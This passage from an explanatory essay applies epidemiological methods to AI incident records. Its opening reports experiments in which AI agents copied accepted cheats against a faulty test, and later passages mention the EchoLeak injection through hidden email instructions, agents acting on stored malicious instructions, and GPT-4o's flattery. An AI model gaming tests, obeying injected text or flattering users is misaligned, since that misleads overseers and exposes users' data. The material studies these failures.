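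The paper's most striking comparison, from its second experiment, was not randomised. The record showed what an agent's real teammates had done in the previous round. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems may lead more agents to cheat than others do. Suppose half of the problems lead 60% of agents to cheat and the other half lead 6% to cheat, with no influence between teammates. Overall, 33% would cheat, the same share as in that experiment's first round, when the record was empty. In teams of four, agents with at least one cheating teammate would still cheat 52% of the time, and the others 10%.

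Experiment 16 rules out that explanation because Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each agent would see. The table shows what share of the 78 agents in each condition cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures are good evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes more cheating. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model in both experiments, the effect is smaller than the contrast between 4% and 94% suggests. The experiments also differed in other ways, so differences between problems may not explain the whole gap.

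In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. This difference needs similar care, because Vaid planted only one cheater in each network and left most agents' neighbours free to cheat or not. Cheating also became more common with each round, so agents with cheating neighbours came disproportionately from later rounds. Vaid did assign whether honest agents would post warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them. This comparison is more reliable, although it rests on 12 networks, not thousands of independent agents.

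Assigning two factors in the same experiment can also show how their effects combine. Vaid varied both the label on a cheat and whether an honest teammate warned against it. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. These percentages could not be calculated from known cheating incidents alone, because those leave out the agents that saw the same things and stayed honest.

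Tests gain this validity by giving up some realism. Vaid notes that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Small details of the set-up can also change the results considerably. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Realism would be harder to achieve in a test of chatbots and children, because researchers cannot ethically expose real children to a dangerous conversation and would have to simulate the children.

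Companies can get more realistic evidence by randomly choosing which real users receive a change, such as a reminder to take a break after an hour, and auditing both groups in the same way. This is ethical only when nobody knows which version is safer and neither is likely to do serious harm.

A test alone also can't show how many real failures a factor causes, because that depends on how often the factor occurs in use. If only one agent in 1,000 saw an accepted cheat, and the cheating rate among those agents rose from 44% to 96%, the overall rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points. Measuring how often the factor occurs would require a random sample of agents' logs from ordinary work.

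## What can be learned when only the incidents are available?

Outside researchers can rarely sample a company's ordinary sessions or run experiments on its users, so they often have only the failures that someone recorded. Epidemiologists have the same problem when controls are hard to find, so they have developed designs that use only cases. These designs answer narrower questions than a comparison with non-failures does, and they depend on assumptions that AI incident records often violate.

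### Case-only analysis

Geneticists often ask whether a gene makes an environmental hazard, such as smoking, more dangerous. *Non-hierarchical logistic models and case-only designs for assessing susceptibility* (Piegorsch, Weinberg and Taylor, 1994) found that data on patients alone can answer this if the gene and the hazard occur independently in the population and the disease is rare. Independence makes the odds ratio in the source population 1, so if R is also 1, the odds ratio among the patients equals F. A value above 1 means that the two factors together multiply the risk by more than the product of their separate effects. Rarity matters only because geneticists usually measure risk in odds, which are close to probabilities when a disease is rare.

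Assuming independence also makes the estimate more precise. With 1,800 failures from the earlier register, where F was 0.36, the 95% confidence interval is 0.28 to 0.46 if the analyst knows that A and B are independent in use. The interval widens to 0.20 to 0.64 if the analyst has to estimate the association in use from 1,800 sampled sessions, because only about 18 of those sessions have both factors.

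As that register showed, an F below 1 does not mean that a combination is safe. If F is above 1 and other evidence shows that each factor raises the risk, the combination must be worse than either adding or multiplying the factors' separate effects would predict. But the failures alone cannot provide that evidence.

In *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research*, Rundle, Bader and colleagues (2022) doubt that independence often holds for injuries. Among pedestrians killed on American roads in 2017 and 2018, they found that drinking was associated with age. This would mean that alcohol endangers pedestrians of some ages more than others if age and drinking were unrelated in the general population, but surveys show that drinking habits vary with age. Rundle and colleagues found several studies comparing drunk and sober pedestrian victims, and none mentioned the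 independence assumption. An association between youth and long conversations in AI incidents would be hard to interpret for the same reason, since young people may use different chatbots from adults and use them differently.

A company can make the assumption true by assigning one factor at random. Suppose it gives a new safeguard to a random half of its users and later finds these failures:

| | Under 18 | 18 or over |
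|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 80 | 80 |
| Without it | 100 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (80 × 200) / (80 × 100) = 2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.0. The safeguard cut failures by 60% among adults but only 20% among minors. The company can also estimate the safeguard's own effect from these failures because it knows that half its users had the safeguard. Geneticists can do something similar. *Methods for modeling gene-environment interplay using polygenic risk scores* describes a case-only method that estimates the effect of a genetic score by taking the score's distribution from an outside dataset.

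Even with random assignment, R can differ from 1. If the safeguard also alerts parents, and the alerts double the chance that someone reports a minor's failure, R is 2. The safeguard would then have worked equally well for both age groups, and reporting would account for the whole odds ratio.

### Other incidents as controls

Rundle and colleagues also describe a design that compares two kinds of case. Researchers studying bladder cancer compared smoking among patients whose tumours had a certain mutation and patients whose tumours did not. An odds ratio of 2 in such a study could mean that smoking doubles the risk of tumours with the mutation and has no effect on the risk of those without it. It could also mean that smoking triples the first risk and raises the second by half, or that it has no effect on the first and halves the second. The odds ratio measures the effect on one kind of tumour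 only if smoking has no effect on the other kind.

Drug safety researchers use the same idea because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people take each drug. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary study, uses two human painkillers to illustrate the problem. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, but far more people may take paracetamol.

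In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004), Rothman, Lanes and Sacks propose treating reports of drug side effects as a case-control study. The cases are reports of the side effect in question, and the controls are reports of other side effects. To study whether companion apps encourage self-harm more often than general assistants do, an analyst could use incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm as the cases and incidents in which a chatbot leaked account data as the controls.

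| | Encouraged self-harm | Leaked account data |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 30 | 20 |
| General assistants | 60 | 120 |

The reporting odds ratio is (30 × 120) / (60 × 20) = 3. The analyst doesn't need to know how many people use each product, because doubling the use of companion apps would double both counts in the top row and leave the ratio unchanged. What remains is

**reporting odds ratio = (how much the factor multiplies the chance of the failure under study) / (how much it multiplies the chance of the comparison failure) × R.**

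Here R is the recording ratio between product type and failure type. The answer of 3 is correct if R is 1 and companion apps are as likely as general assistants to leak data. If R is 1 but companion apps leak data twice as often as general assistants, they encourage self-harm six times as often.

The older measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares shares of reports. Self-harm makes up 60% of the companion apps' reports and 33% of the general assistants' reports, a ratio of 1.8. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks reject this measure because it does not estimate relative risk. They also value the odds ratio because analysts who use it must decide which reports belong among the controls. Reports of delusions, for example, would be poor controls because the design of companion apps may contribute to delusions too.

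### How publicity changes the reporting odds ratio

Publicity does not always distort the odds ratio. The ratio stays at 3 if journalists cover companion apps twice as much for every type of failure, or if a lawsuit makes people twice as likely to report self-harm involving any chatbot. It changes only when publicity affects reporting of one combination of product and failure beyond its separate effects on reporting of that product and that failure.

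Drug safety researchers call this kind of stimulated reporting notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* attributes it to media attention, regulators' warnings and active safety projects. For example, *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* suggests that doctors became more likely to report a severe brain infection in patients taking natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, after intense coverage of that risk. If coverage of self-harm involving companion apps tripled the chance that someone reported such a case, the 30 cases would become 90 and the odds ratio would rise from 3 to 9 without any change in the apps.

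Publicity about a rival product can hide a real risk. If a famous case involving a general assistant quadrupled the self-harm reports about general assistants from 60 to 240, the odds ratio would fall to 0.75, and companion apps would look slightly protective. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* uses the term "masking effect" for the underestimation of a side effect because of its association with other drugs. The same study describes a spillover effect, in which attention to one drug increases reports about similar ones. Spillover can help an analyst studying a single companion app, because comparing it with other companion apps would cancel some of the effect of their shared publicity.

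Even a strong signal can be false. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, early reports linked statins, which lower cholesterol, with the nerve disease ALS, but an FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk. Drug safety researchers therefore treat a high reporting odds ratio as a reason to investigate, but a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality analyses found that many overstated the evidence for a causal link.

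### Each failure as its own control

A different design compares the moments before a failure with an earlier period for the same person. Redelmeier and Tibshirani used it in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997) to study 699 drivers in Toronto who owned mobile phones and had been in a collision that damaged property but injured nobody. They checked each driver's billing records for calls in the ten minutes before the collision and at the same time the day before.

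Of the 699 drivers, 170 had used the phone just before the collision, 37 had used it in the earlier period, the day before, and 13 had used it in both. The comparison depends only on drivers who used the phone in one period but not the other. There were 157 who used it only before the collision and 24 who used it only the day before, a ratio of 6.5. Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover study. Because each driver is compared with themselves, as in the earlier comparison of acne patients, stable traits such as age and skill cannot explain the difference.

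The main difficulty is that a driver who was not on the road the day before could not have crashed then. In a pilot survey of 100 drivers, 35% had not driven during the control period. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore divided their unadjusted estimate of 6.5 by 1.5 and reported that phone use multiplied the risk of a crash by 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.5). They acknowledged that the calls might not be the cause, because stress, for example, could make someone phone more and drive worse.

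Young (2012), in *Cell phone use and crash risk*, argued that this correction was much too small. He used GPS records from 439 vehicles in the Seattle area to compare the same time window on consecutive days. Even when the earlier window contained some driving, it contained only about a quarter as much as the later one. Adjusting for this reduced the risk ratio from about 4 down to 1, meaning no extra risk. Redelmeier and Tibshirani, however, held in *Car phones and car crashes* that their study had probably underestimated the risk.

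Both corrections make sense only if people phone much less when they are not driving. If they phone just as often from a parked car or a desk, the calls in the control period reflect their normal phone use, and no correction is necessary. Redelmeier and Tibshirani traced 72 drivers who were sure they had driven in both periods and found a ratio of 7.0, close to the uncorrected 6.5, which suggests that no correction is needed. But this check does not settle the dispute, because the drivers were remembering journeys from more than a year earlier, the confidence interval ran from 3.7 to 15.5, and someone who drove for two of the ten minutes would also have said yes.

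Later studies chose control periods in which the person was definitely driving. *A case-crossover study of alcohol consumption* found that only 16% of respondents had been driving six hours before their crash, and 40% twenty-four hours before. It therefore used each driver's first earlier episode of driving between 6 and 18 hours before the crash as the control period, which kept 57% of them in the study. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, had in-car video of 3,593 drivers and compared phone use in the six seconds before a crash with phone use in up to four six-second segments of the same driver's ordinary driving, at a similar speed and in similar light and weather.

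### The hour before an AI agent fails

The same design could work for AI agents that run for days and keep detailed logs. Suppose researchers have logs from 100 deployments that each failed once, and want to know whether agents fail more often when nobody is watching. They compare the hour before each failure with an hour from the previous day.

| | Unattended in the earlier hour | Attended in the earlier hour |
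|---|---|---|
| Unattended in the hour before failure | 20 | 40 |
| Attended in the hour before failure | 10 | 30 |

The ratio is 40 / 10 = 4, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 8.0. The customer, the agent's permissions and the model cannot explain the result unless they changed between the two hours.

The earlier hour must be one in which the agent was working, just as the drivers had to be driving. If many of the earlier hours fall at night, when the agent is idle and nobody is watching it, being unattended will seem less dangerous than it is. Researchers also need to know when the failure began. If an agent deleted a backup on Monday and nobody noticed until Thursday, they would pick the wrong hour. Sidhu and colleagues list when an AI incident begins and ends as an open problem. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had exact times for only 231 of their 699 collisions. For the rest, they used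 the earliest available estimate to avoid counting calls that drivers made after the crash.

The factor's effect must also be brief. *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency* explains that a factor present in one period should affect the outcome only in that period. An agent with a memory can violate this assumption if it reads a malicious instruction on Tuesday and acts on it on Wednesday. The comparison would then count Tuesday as a safe period in which the instruction was present.

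Neither factor in the running chatbot example suits this design. A conversation is always longer in the hour before the failure than in any earlier hour, so length would look dangerous even if it were harmless. A user's age is the same in both hours, so the comparison cannot show its effect.

Comparing each deployment with itself does not correct for selective recording either. If people are half as likely to discover a failure when the agent was unattended, the true ratio in the example is 8 rather than 4. This comparison also requires logs from before the failure, which public incident records do not contain.

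### Confirmed failures and false alarms

Vaccine researchers often choose their controls from people who came to the same clinic with the same symptoms as the cases. In a test-negative study of influenza, doctors test everyone who arrives with a flu-like illness. Patients who test positive are the cases, and the others are the controls. *Test-Negative Designs* (Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2019) describes the controls as patients who had the same tests, for the same reasons, at the same place.

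Suppose 100 of the 300 patients who test positive are vaccinated, and 350 of the 700 who test negative are vaccinated. The odds ratio is (100 / 200) / (350 / 350) = 0.5. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* defines the vaccine's effectiveness as one minus the odds ratio, which is 50% here. This estimate is correct only if the vaccine has no effect on the other illnesses that cause the same symptoms.

The test-negative design aims to remove a confounder. People who readily see a doctor are more likely to get vaccinated and may also take other precautions against infection. If a study includes only people who sought care, they may all be similar in this respect. But Sullivan, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cowling (2016), in *Theoretical Basis of the Test-Negative Study Design*, used causal diagrams to examine where bias can still enter. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Double Negative Control Inference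 in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*, argue that studying only tested people can introduce collider bias. Some patients who seek care do so much more readily than others, and testing depends on both this readiness and infection, which makes it a collider. Among tested people, readiness and infection can become associated. Because readiness also affects vaccination, vaccination can then appear to prevent infection when it does not.

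The AI equivalent would compare user reports that reviewers confirmed with reports they rejected. Suppose a chatbot has an optional safety filter that does nothing. Careful users and careless users each receive, as a group, 100 harmful answers and 100 false alarms (harmless answers that look alarming). The filter is on for 80% of the careful users' answers and 20% of the careless users'. Careful users report 90% of both kinds of answer, while careless users report 60% of the harmful answers and 10% of the false alarms.

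| | Confirmed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 84 | 74 |
| Filter off | 66 | 26 |

The odds ratio is 0.45, so the useless filter appears 55% effective. Careless users rarely had the filter on, and they make up 40% of the confirmed reports but only 10% of the false alarms. If careless users reported real failures and false alarms at the same rate, even a very low one, the odds ratio would be 1. Comparing careful users only with other careful users would also give 1, but a company may not know which users are careful.

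Vaccine researchers can reduce the problem by including only patients whose symptoms meet a fixed definition, as *Revisiting assumptions in test-negative studies for estimating vaccine effectiveness* recommends. A chatbot company could count only reports about answers that name a method of self-harm. Careless users might then be about as likely to report a false alarm as a true failure, because both would look equally serious to them.

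An effective filter could also violate the assumption about other illnesses. If it blocked half of the harmful answers and half of the harmless ones that look alarming, both counts would fall by half and the filter would appear to have no effect.

### Investigating one incident

One verified case is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, and a detailed investigation can also show why it failed.

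*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for such investigations that sorts causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent notices information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

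The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user clicking anything. The public record shows that Copilot's software failed to filter out the malicious text or block the leak. It does not show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two explanations need different fixes. To choose between them, investigators would need the text the model received, its intermediate reasoning and its outputs. Even the reasoning might mislead them, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

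Developers can also have trouble finding the cause of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. A coding form that allowed only one primary cause could not have recorded this combination.

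Investigators with access to the same model version, settings and tools can rerun an incident and change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent leaks data in 30 of 100 reruns with the original malicious email and faulty filter, in none of 100 without the email, and in none of 100 with the email and a repaired filter. This is good evidence that the leak needed both the email and the faulty filter, although none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Selective recording cannot distort this result, because the investigators see every rerun. But the reruns do not show how often agents with faulty filters receive such emails in ordinary use.

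Investigators can rerun a failure only if its records still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers arrange to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period when an incident needs more investigation, and keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work such as making financial decisions. Without an extension, the logs of a failure discovered after two months may already have been deleted.

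## Can a selective collection be corrected or its error bounded?

Berkson saw no way to correct a hospital sample without data that would already answer the researcher's question. Sackett noted that collecting such data would lose the savings in time and money that make hospital studies attractive. He also considered sampling errors like this one harder to prevent than measurement errors, which researchers can often avoid, for example by not telling interviewers who is ill.

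Statisticians have since found several ways to work with selective data, but each needs outside information about the unrecorded cases or an assumption in its place.

### Weighting the records

If an analyst knows the recording probability for each combination of factors, they can correct the counts by dividing each one by its recording probability. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* explains that if people of a certain kind have a 25% chance of entering a dataset, each one in it should count as four. The table applies this correction to the running example in which either factor draws attention.

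| | Records | Recording probability | Records divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 198 | 0.1981 | 1,000 |
| A only | 981 | 0.109 | 9,000 |
| B only | 981 | 0.109 | 9,000 |
| Neither | 810 | 0.01 | 81,000 |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | | 1 |

A company cannot estimate these probabilities from the records, because they contain no unrecorded failures. It could estimate them from the random audit of 100,000 sessions described earlier, by checking which of the failures found there had reached the database. But only about two of the 10 audited failures with both factors would be in the database. With weights based on so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected odds ratio would run from about 0.19 to 5.3. Berkson's objection applies here, because the audited failures alone give a narrower interval, about 0.5 to 2, and the analyst would do better to use them and ignore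 the database.

Weighting is more useful when the records contain something that the audit does not. For example, news reports might include whether a user had confided in a relative, which is not in any chatbot log. If recording depends only on A and B, the audit's weights also correct the association between A and confiding in a relative. That condition is hard to meet, because many features can affect who enters a sample. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, who had been tested for COVID-19 early in the pandemic with those who had not. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with being tested.

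The weights must also reflect how the factors combine to affect recording. In the example where only the combination is news, the database records 3.8% of failures with A and 1.1% of those without it, and the rates for B are the same. An analyst who knew only these averages might make one weight for A and another for B, then multiply them. The odds ratio would stay at 5, because weights built this way always cancel out when it is calculated.

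Researchers without an audit sometimes take the probabilities from other data. Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024), in *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, studied patients admitted with Covid-19 to a South London hospital trust. Black patients seemed less likely to die than white patients, contrary to the published literature. National data showed that, among adults who did not die of the disease, Black adults were about 1.9 times as likely as white adults to have been in hospital with it. The data did not show how many of those who died had been in hospital, so Learoyd and colleagues assumed 90% in every ethnic group. These figures imply an R of about 0.53. Weighting brought the result closer to the literature.

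Other figures suggested that only 72% to 82% of Covid-19 deaths in London happened in hospital. This would change R only if the share differed between groups, and there were no local figures by ethnicity. Learoyd and colleagues tried several plausible differences, and their conclusion held. Researchers who study AI failures have no comparable national data to borrow.

Weighting cannot correct for a combination of factors that never gets recorded. If a newspaper ignores every failure involving an adult in a short conversation, its archive has no such cases to weight. Very low recording probabilities are nearly as bad. If the database recorded one in 10,000 of the 81,000 failures with neither factor, it would contain about eight of them, and one more record would raise the estimated total by 10,000.

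### Counting what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists:

**estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both lists.**

Suppose one list has 200 failures, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list includes 30 of the second list's 150 failures, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all failures, there were 1,000 in total.

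Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, applied the method to people killed by American police in 2015. They compared a list the Guardian compiled from news reports with official death certificates. The two lists shared 487 deaths, while 599 were only on the Guardian's list and 36 only in the official data. The estimate for deaths on neither list is 599 × 36 / 487, or about 44, which brings the total to 1,166. By this estimate, the Guardian's list included about 93% of the deaths and the official data about 45%.

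The formula assumes that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. AI incident databases are likely to violate this assumption because both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor collect news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and the press covers 100 of them. One database picks up 60 of the 100 and the other 50, with 30 in common. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is the number of failures the press covered.

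Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known, by replaying AI agents' recorded actions while outages interrupted the logs. With two logs that lost data in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and the estimates were on average 54 too low. When the estimate also used a record of what the agents had changed by the end, which did not depend on those logs, the interval contained the true count in 269 runs.

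Even with a good third source, errors could occur without warning. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final record. The interval was barely wider than before, but it contained the true count only 19% of the time.

Dependence between lists causes a larger error when both lists miss more cases. Feldman and colleagues repeated their calculation with the strongest dependence reported in earlier work on homicides in other countries, and their total rose only to 1,233. Assuming the same dependence in the first example would raise the estimate from 1,000 to about 2,000, because most of those failures are on neither list.

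Analysts also have to recognise when two records describe the same event. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository have different data structures and slightly different scopes. If an analyst missed 10 of the 30 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Missed matches raise the estimate and shared news sources lower it, so a plausible estimate could result from two large, offsetting errors.

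Even a correct total would not correct an association, because it can only scale all four cells of the table equally. The analyst has to estimate the missing failures separately for each combination of factors. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes this approach, estimating unreported incidents separately for each group. In the next table, the press list follows the rule that either factor draws attention. A second list, made from customer complaints, includes 20% of failures with both factors and 10% of all others.

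| | Press list | Complaints list | On both | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 198 | 200 | 40 | 1,000 |
| A only | 981 | 900 | 98 | 9,000 |
| B only | 981 | 900 | 98 | 9,000 |
| Neither | 810 | 8,100 | 81 | 81,000 |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 2 | | 1 |

One list gives an odds ratio that is too high and the other gives one that is too low, but together they recover the right one. Combining the lists answers Berkson's objection better than weighting does, because neither list was sufficient alone. The method works only if the lists are independent within each of the four groups. If lawsuits doubled the overlap between the lists among failures with both factors, the estimated size of that group would fall to 500 and the odds ratio to 0.5.

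The method also needs many records. These two lists have about 13,000 entries between them. With a hundredth as many, the expected number of failures that have both factors and appear on both lists would be less than one.

### How selective would recording have to be?

An analyst who cannot estimate R can still calculate what value of R would explain a result. Suppose two factors have an odds ratio of 3 among the records. Selective recording would explain the whole association if the database records 15% of failures with both factors and 5% of all others, because R is then 0.15 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 3. It would also do so if the database records 8.7% of failures with both factors or neither and 5% of those with just one.

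The second pattern is the least selective one that gives an R of 3. In general, if the highest of the four recording probabilities is k times the lowest, R must lie between 1/k² and k². So for recording alone to explain an odds ratio, k must be at least the square root of that odds ratio. For the odds ratio of 1.7 between malicious use and sexual images in the incidents involving children, k needs to be only 1.3. For the odds ratio of 122 between Kosovo and political influence operations, k must be at least 11, which is believable when an editor has searched for exactly that combination.

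Griffith and colleagues automated the answering of this kind of question for a report that smokers were less likely to catch Covid-19. Their formula for the error when there is no real effect is the same cross-product as R. They tried many combinations of selection probabilities, and 40% of them produced at least a twofold association, protective or harmful, when there was no real effect. That percentage depends on which combinations they chose to try, so it is not the probability that the smoking report was wrong.

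Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derive a limit for cases where an unmeasured feature, U, connects selection with the outcome. An analyst could use it to ask whether deaths are more common among failures with long conversations than among those with short ones. U might be whether the family sued. The limit depends on four numbers:

- a₁ is the most that U can multiply the risk of death among failures with long conversations.
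- a₀ is the same for failures with short conversations.
- b₁ is how many times as common some value of U, such as a lawsuit, is among recorded failures with long conversations as among unrecorded ones.
- b₀ is how many times as common some value of U, such as no lawsuit, is among unrecorded failures with short conversations as among recorded ones.

Selection then cannot multiply the risk ratio by more than

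[a₁b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)].

Smith and VanderWeele apply this to a study that linked Zika infection in pregnancy to microcephaly (an abnormally small head), with an odds ratio of 73.1. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If poor access to medical care doubled the risk of microcephaly in both groups, and the b values were 1.7 and 1.5, the limit would be 1.51, and the true odds ratio would still be at least 48.

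They also give a single summary figure, the value that all four numbers would have to reach if they were equal. For a risk ratio RR, it is √RR + √(RR − √RR). This is 16.6 for the Zika study, far above the effects that epidemiologists usually see, but only 2.9 for a risk ratio of 3. A figure of 2.9 gives an analyst of AI incidents little reason to rule out selection bias, because lawsuits could easily be hundreds of times as common among recorded failures as among unrecorded ones, and one very large number can make up for others below 2.9.

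Smith and VanderWeele also use the method to test whether selection explains the gap between two odds ratios, 11.98 and 2.30, from the dispute over oestrogens and endometrial cancer. For selection to explain the lower figure, endometrial cancer would have to be more than 5.2 times as common among non-users who had a diagnostic procedure as among those who had none. That is easy to believe, because bleeding is a common reason for the procedure and the main symptom of the cancer.

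These limits assume the analyst has already dealt with confounding and measurement error. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends them to several errors at once, and *SelectionBias* (2023) describes software that calculates them and later alternatives. In a database of failures, the limits apply only to outcomes that vary among the records, such as death, and not to failure itself.

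### The E-value and Manski bounds

Srivastava and Sah propose two other tools for AI incident data. One is the E-value, RR + √(RR(RR − 1)), which is 5.4 for a risk ratio of 3. An unmeasured confounder could explain that result only if its associations with the factor and with the outcome were both at least 5.4, or if one was weaker and the other stronger. They describe this correctly, but in a discussion of selection bias, where a reader could mistake 5.4 for the strength of selection needed to explain the result. Under the general limit for selection, four associations of 2.9 each are enough. The E-value formula applies to selection only in special cases, such as when the outcome is more common among recorded cases than unrecorded ones, both with the factor and without it.

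The other tool comes from the economist Charles Manski, whose bounds make no assumptions about the missing cases. In the running example, the database records 2,970 of 100,000 failures, and 40% of the records have factor A. The share of all failures with A could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the unrecorded failures had it, to 98.2%, if all of them did. The true share is 10%, but the bounds also allow almost any other value. The bounds on the odds ratio between A and B run from about 0.00007 to 2,500.

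Such bounds are much tighter when coverage is nearly complete. Firearms caused 1,008 of the 1,086 police killings on the Guardian's list that met the official definition. If the true total was 1,166, firearms caused between 86% and 93% of the deaths, whatever caused the 80 deaths that the newspaper missed. Coverage of AI incidents is far lower, so an analyst has to make some assumption about the unrecorded failures to learn anything from bounds.

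### Checks with known answers

The earlier checks with harmless drugs and dark mode tested whether a single factor seemed to cause an outcome. An analyst who has only the records can instead check whether two factors that cannot be causally linked are associated in them.

Geneticists have a particularly good check for selective participation. Most genetic variants are on chromosomes that men and women share, so each of these variants should be about equally common in both sexes. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* describes a study that found variants whose frequency differed between male and female volunteers. The proposed explanation was that these variants affected willingness to take part differently in men and women. According to *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias*, the error from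 this difference can be very large when the participation rate is low.

The check misses variants that affect both sexes' participation in a similar way. For these variants, R for sex and the variant is close to 1, even though the sample may be far from representative.

A check can also fail because of measurement error. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites later work showing that many of the apparent links in UK Biobank came from laboratory probes that had bound to the sex chromosomes by mistake. The right answer to a check is also not always certain. *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans* considers whether some variants affect men's and women's survival differently, which would produce a real difference in frequency between adult men and women.

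For AI incidents, the two factors should both affect recording, or the check will pass however selective the database is. With robotaxi crashes, the factors could be whether the company is famous and whether the crash happened on a quiet news day. There is no reason for famous companies' crashes to fall on quiet days more often than other companies' crashes do. Suppose newspapers cover 20% of famous companies' crashes on any day, but 6% of obscure companies' crashes on quiet days and 2% on busy ones. R is then 0.20 × 0.02 / (0.20 × 0.06) = 0.33, so the odds that a recorded crash happened on a quiet day would be about a third as high for famous companies as for obscure ones.

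An analyst who found this would know that press coverage had distorted at least one association in the database. The analyst could not infer R for any other pair from this result, such as youth and long conversations, because journalists may respond to that combination differently.

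## Do reporting laws remove the problem?

Lawmakers can change which failures get recorded, which would leave analysts with less bias to correct. If a company has to report a death, the record no longer depends on whether a journalist covers it or the family sues. But every reporting law defines which failures must be reported, so the record is still selective.

Most laws set the reporting threshold at serious harm. Even if companies reported every severe failure, the register would still have an odds ratio of 0.44 between the two factors in the earlier example, which are unrelated but each make failures more severe. The register would also leave out non-failures, so researchers could not use it to tell whether either factor raises the risk of failure.

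### Who must report what

The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027.

| | Who reports | What | To whom, and how soon | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority or the EU's AI Office; 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish reports |
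| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities; without undue delay | No duty to publish reports |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
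| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as in California | New York State, 72 hours | No duty to publish reports |

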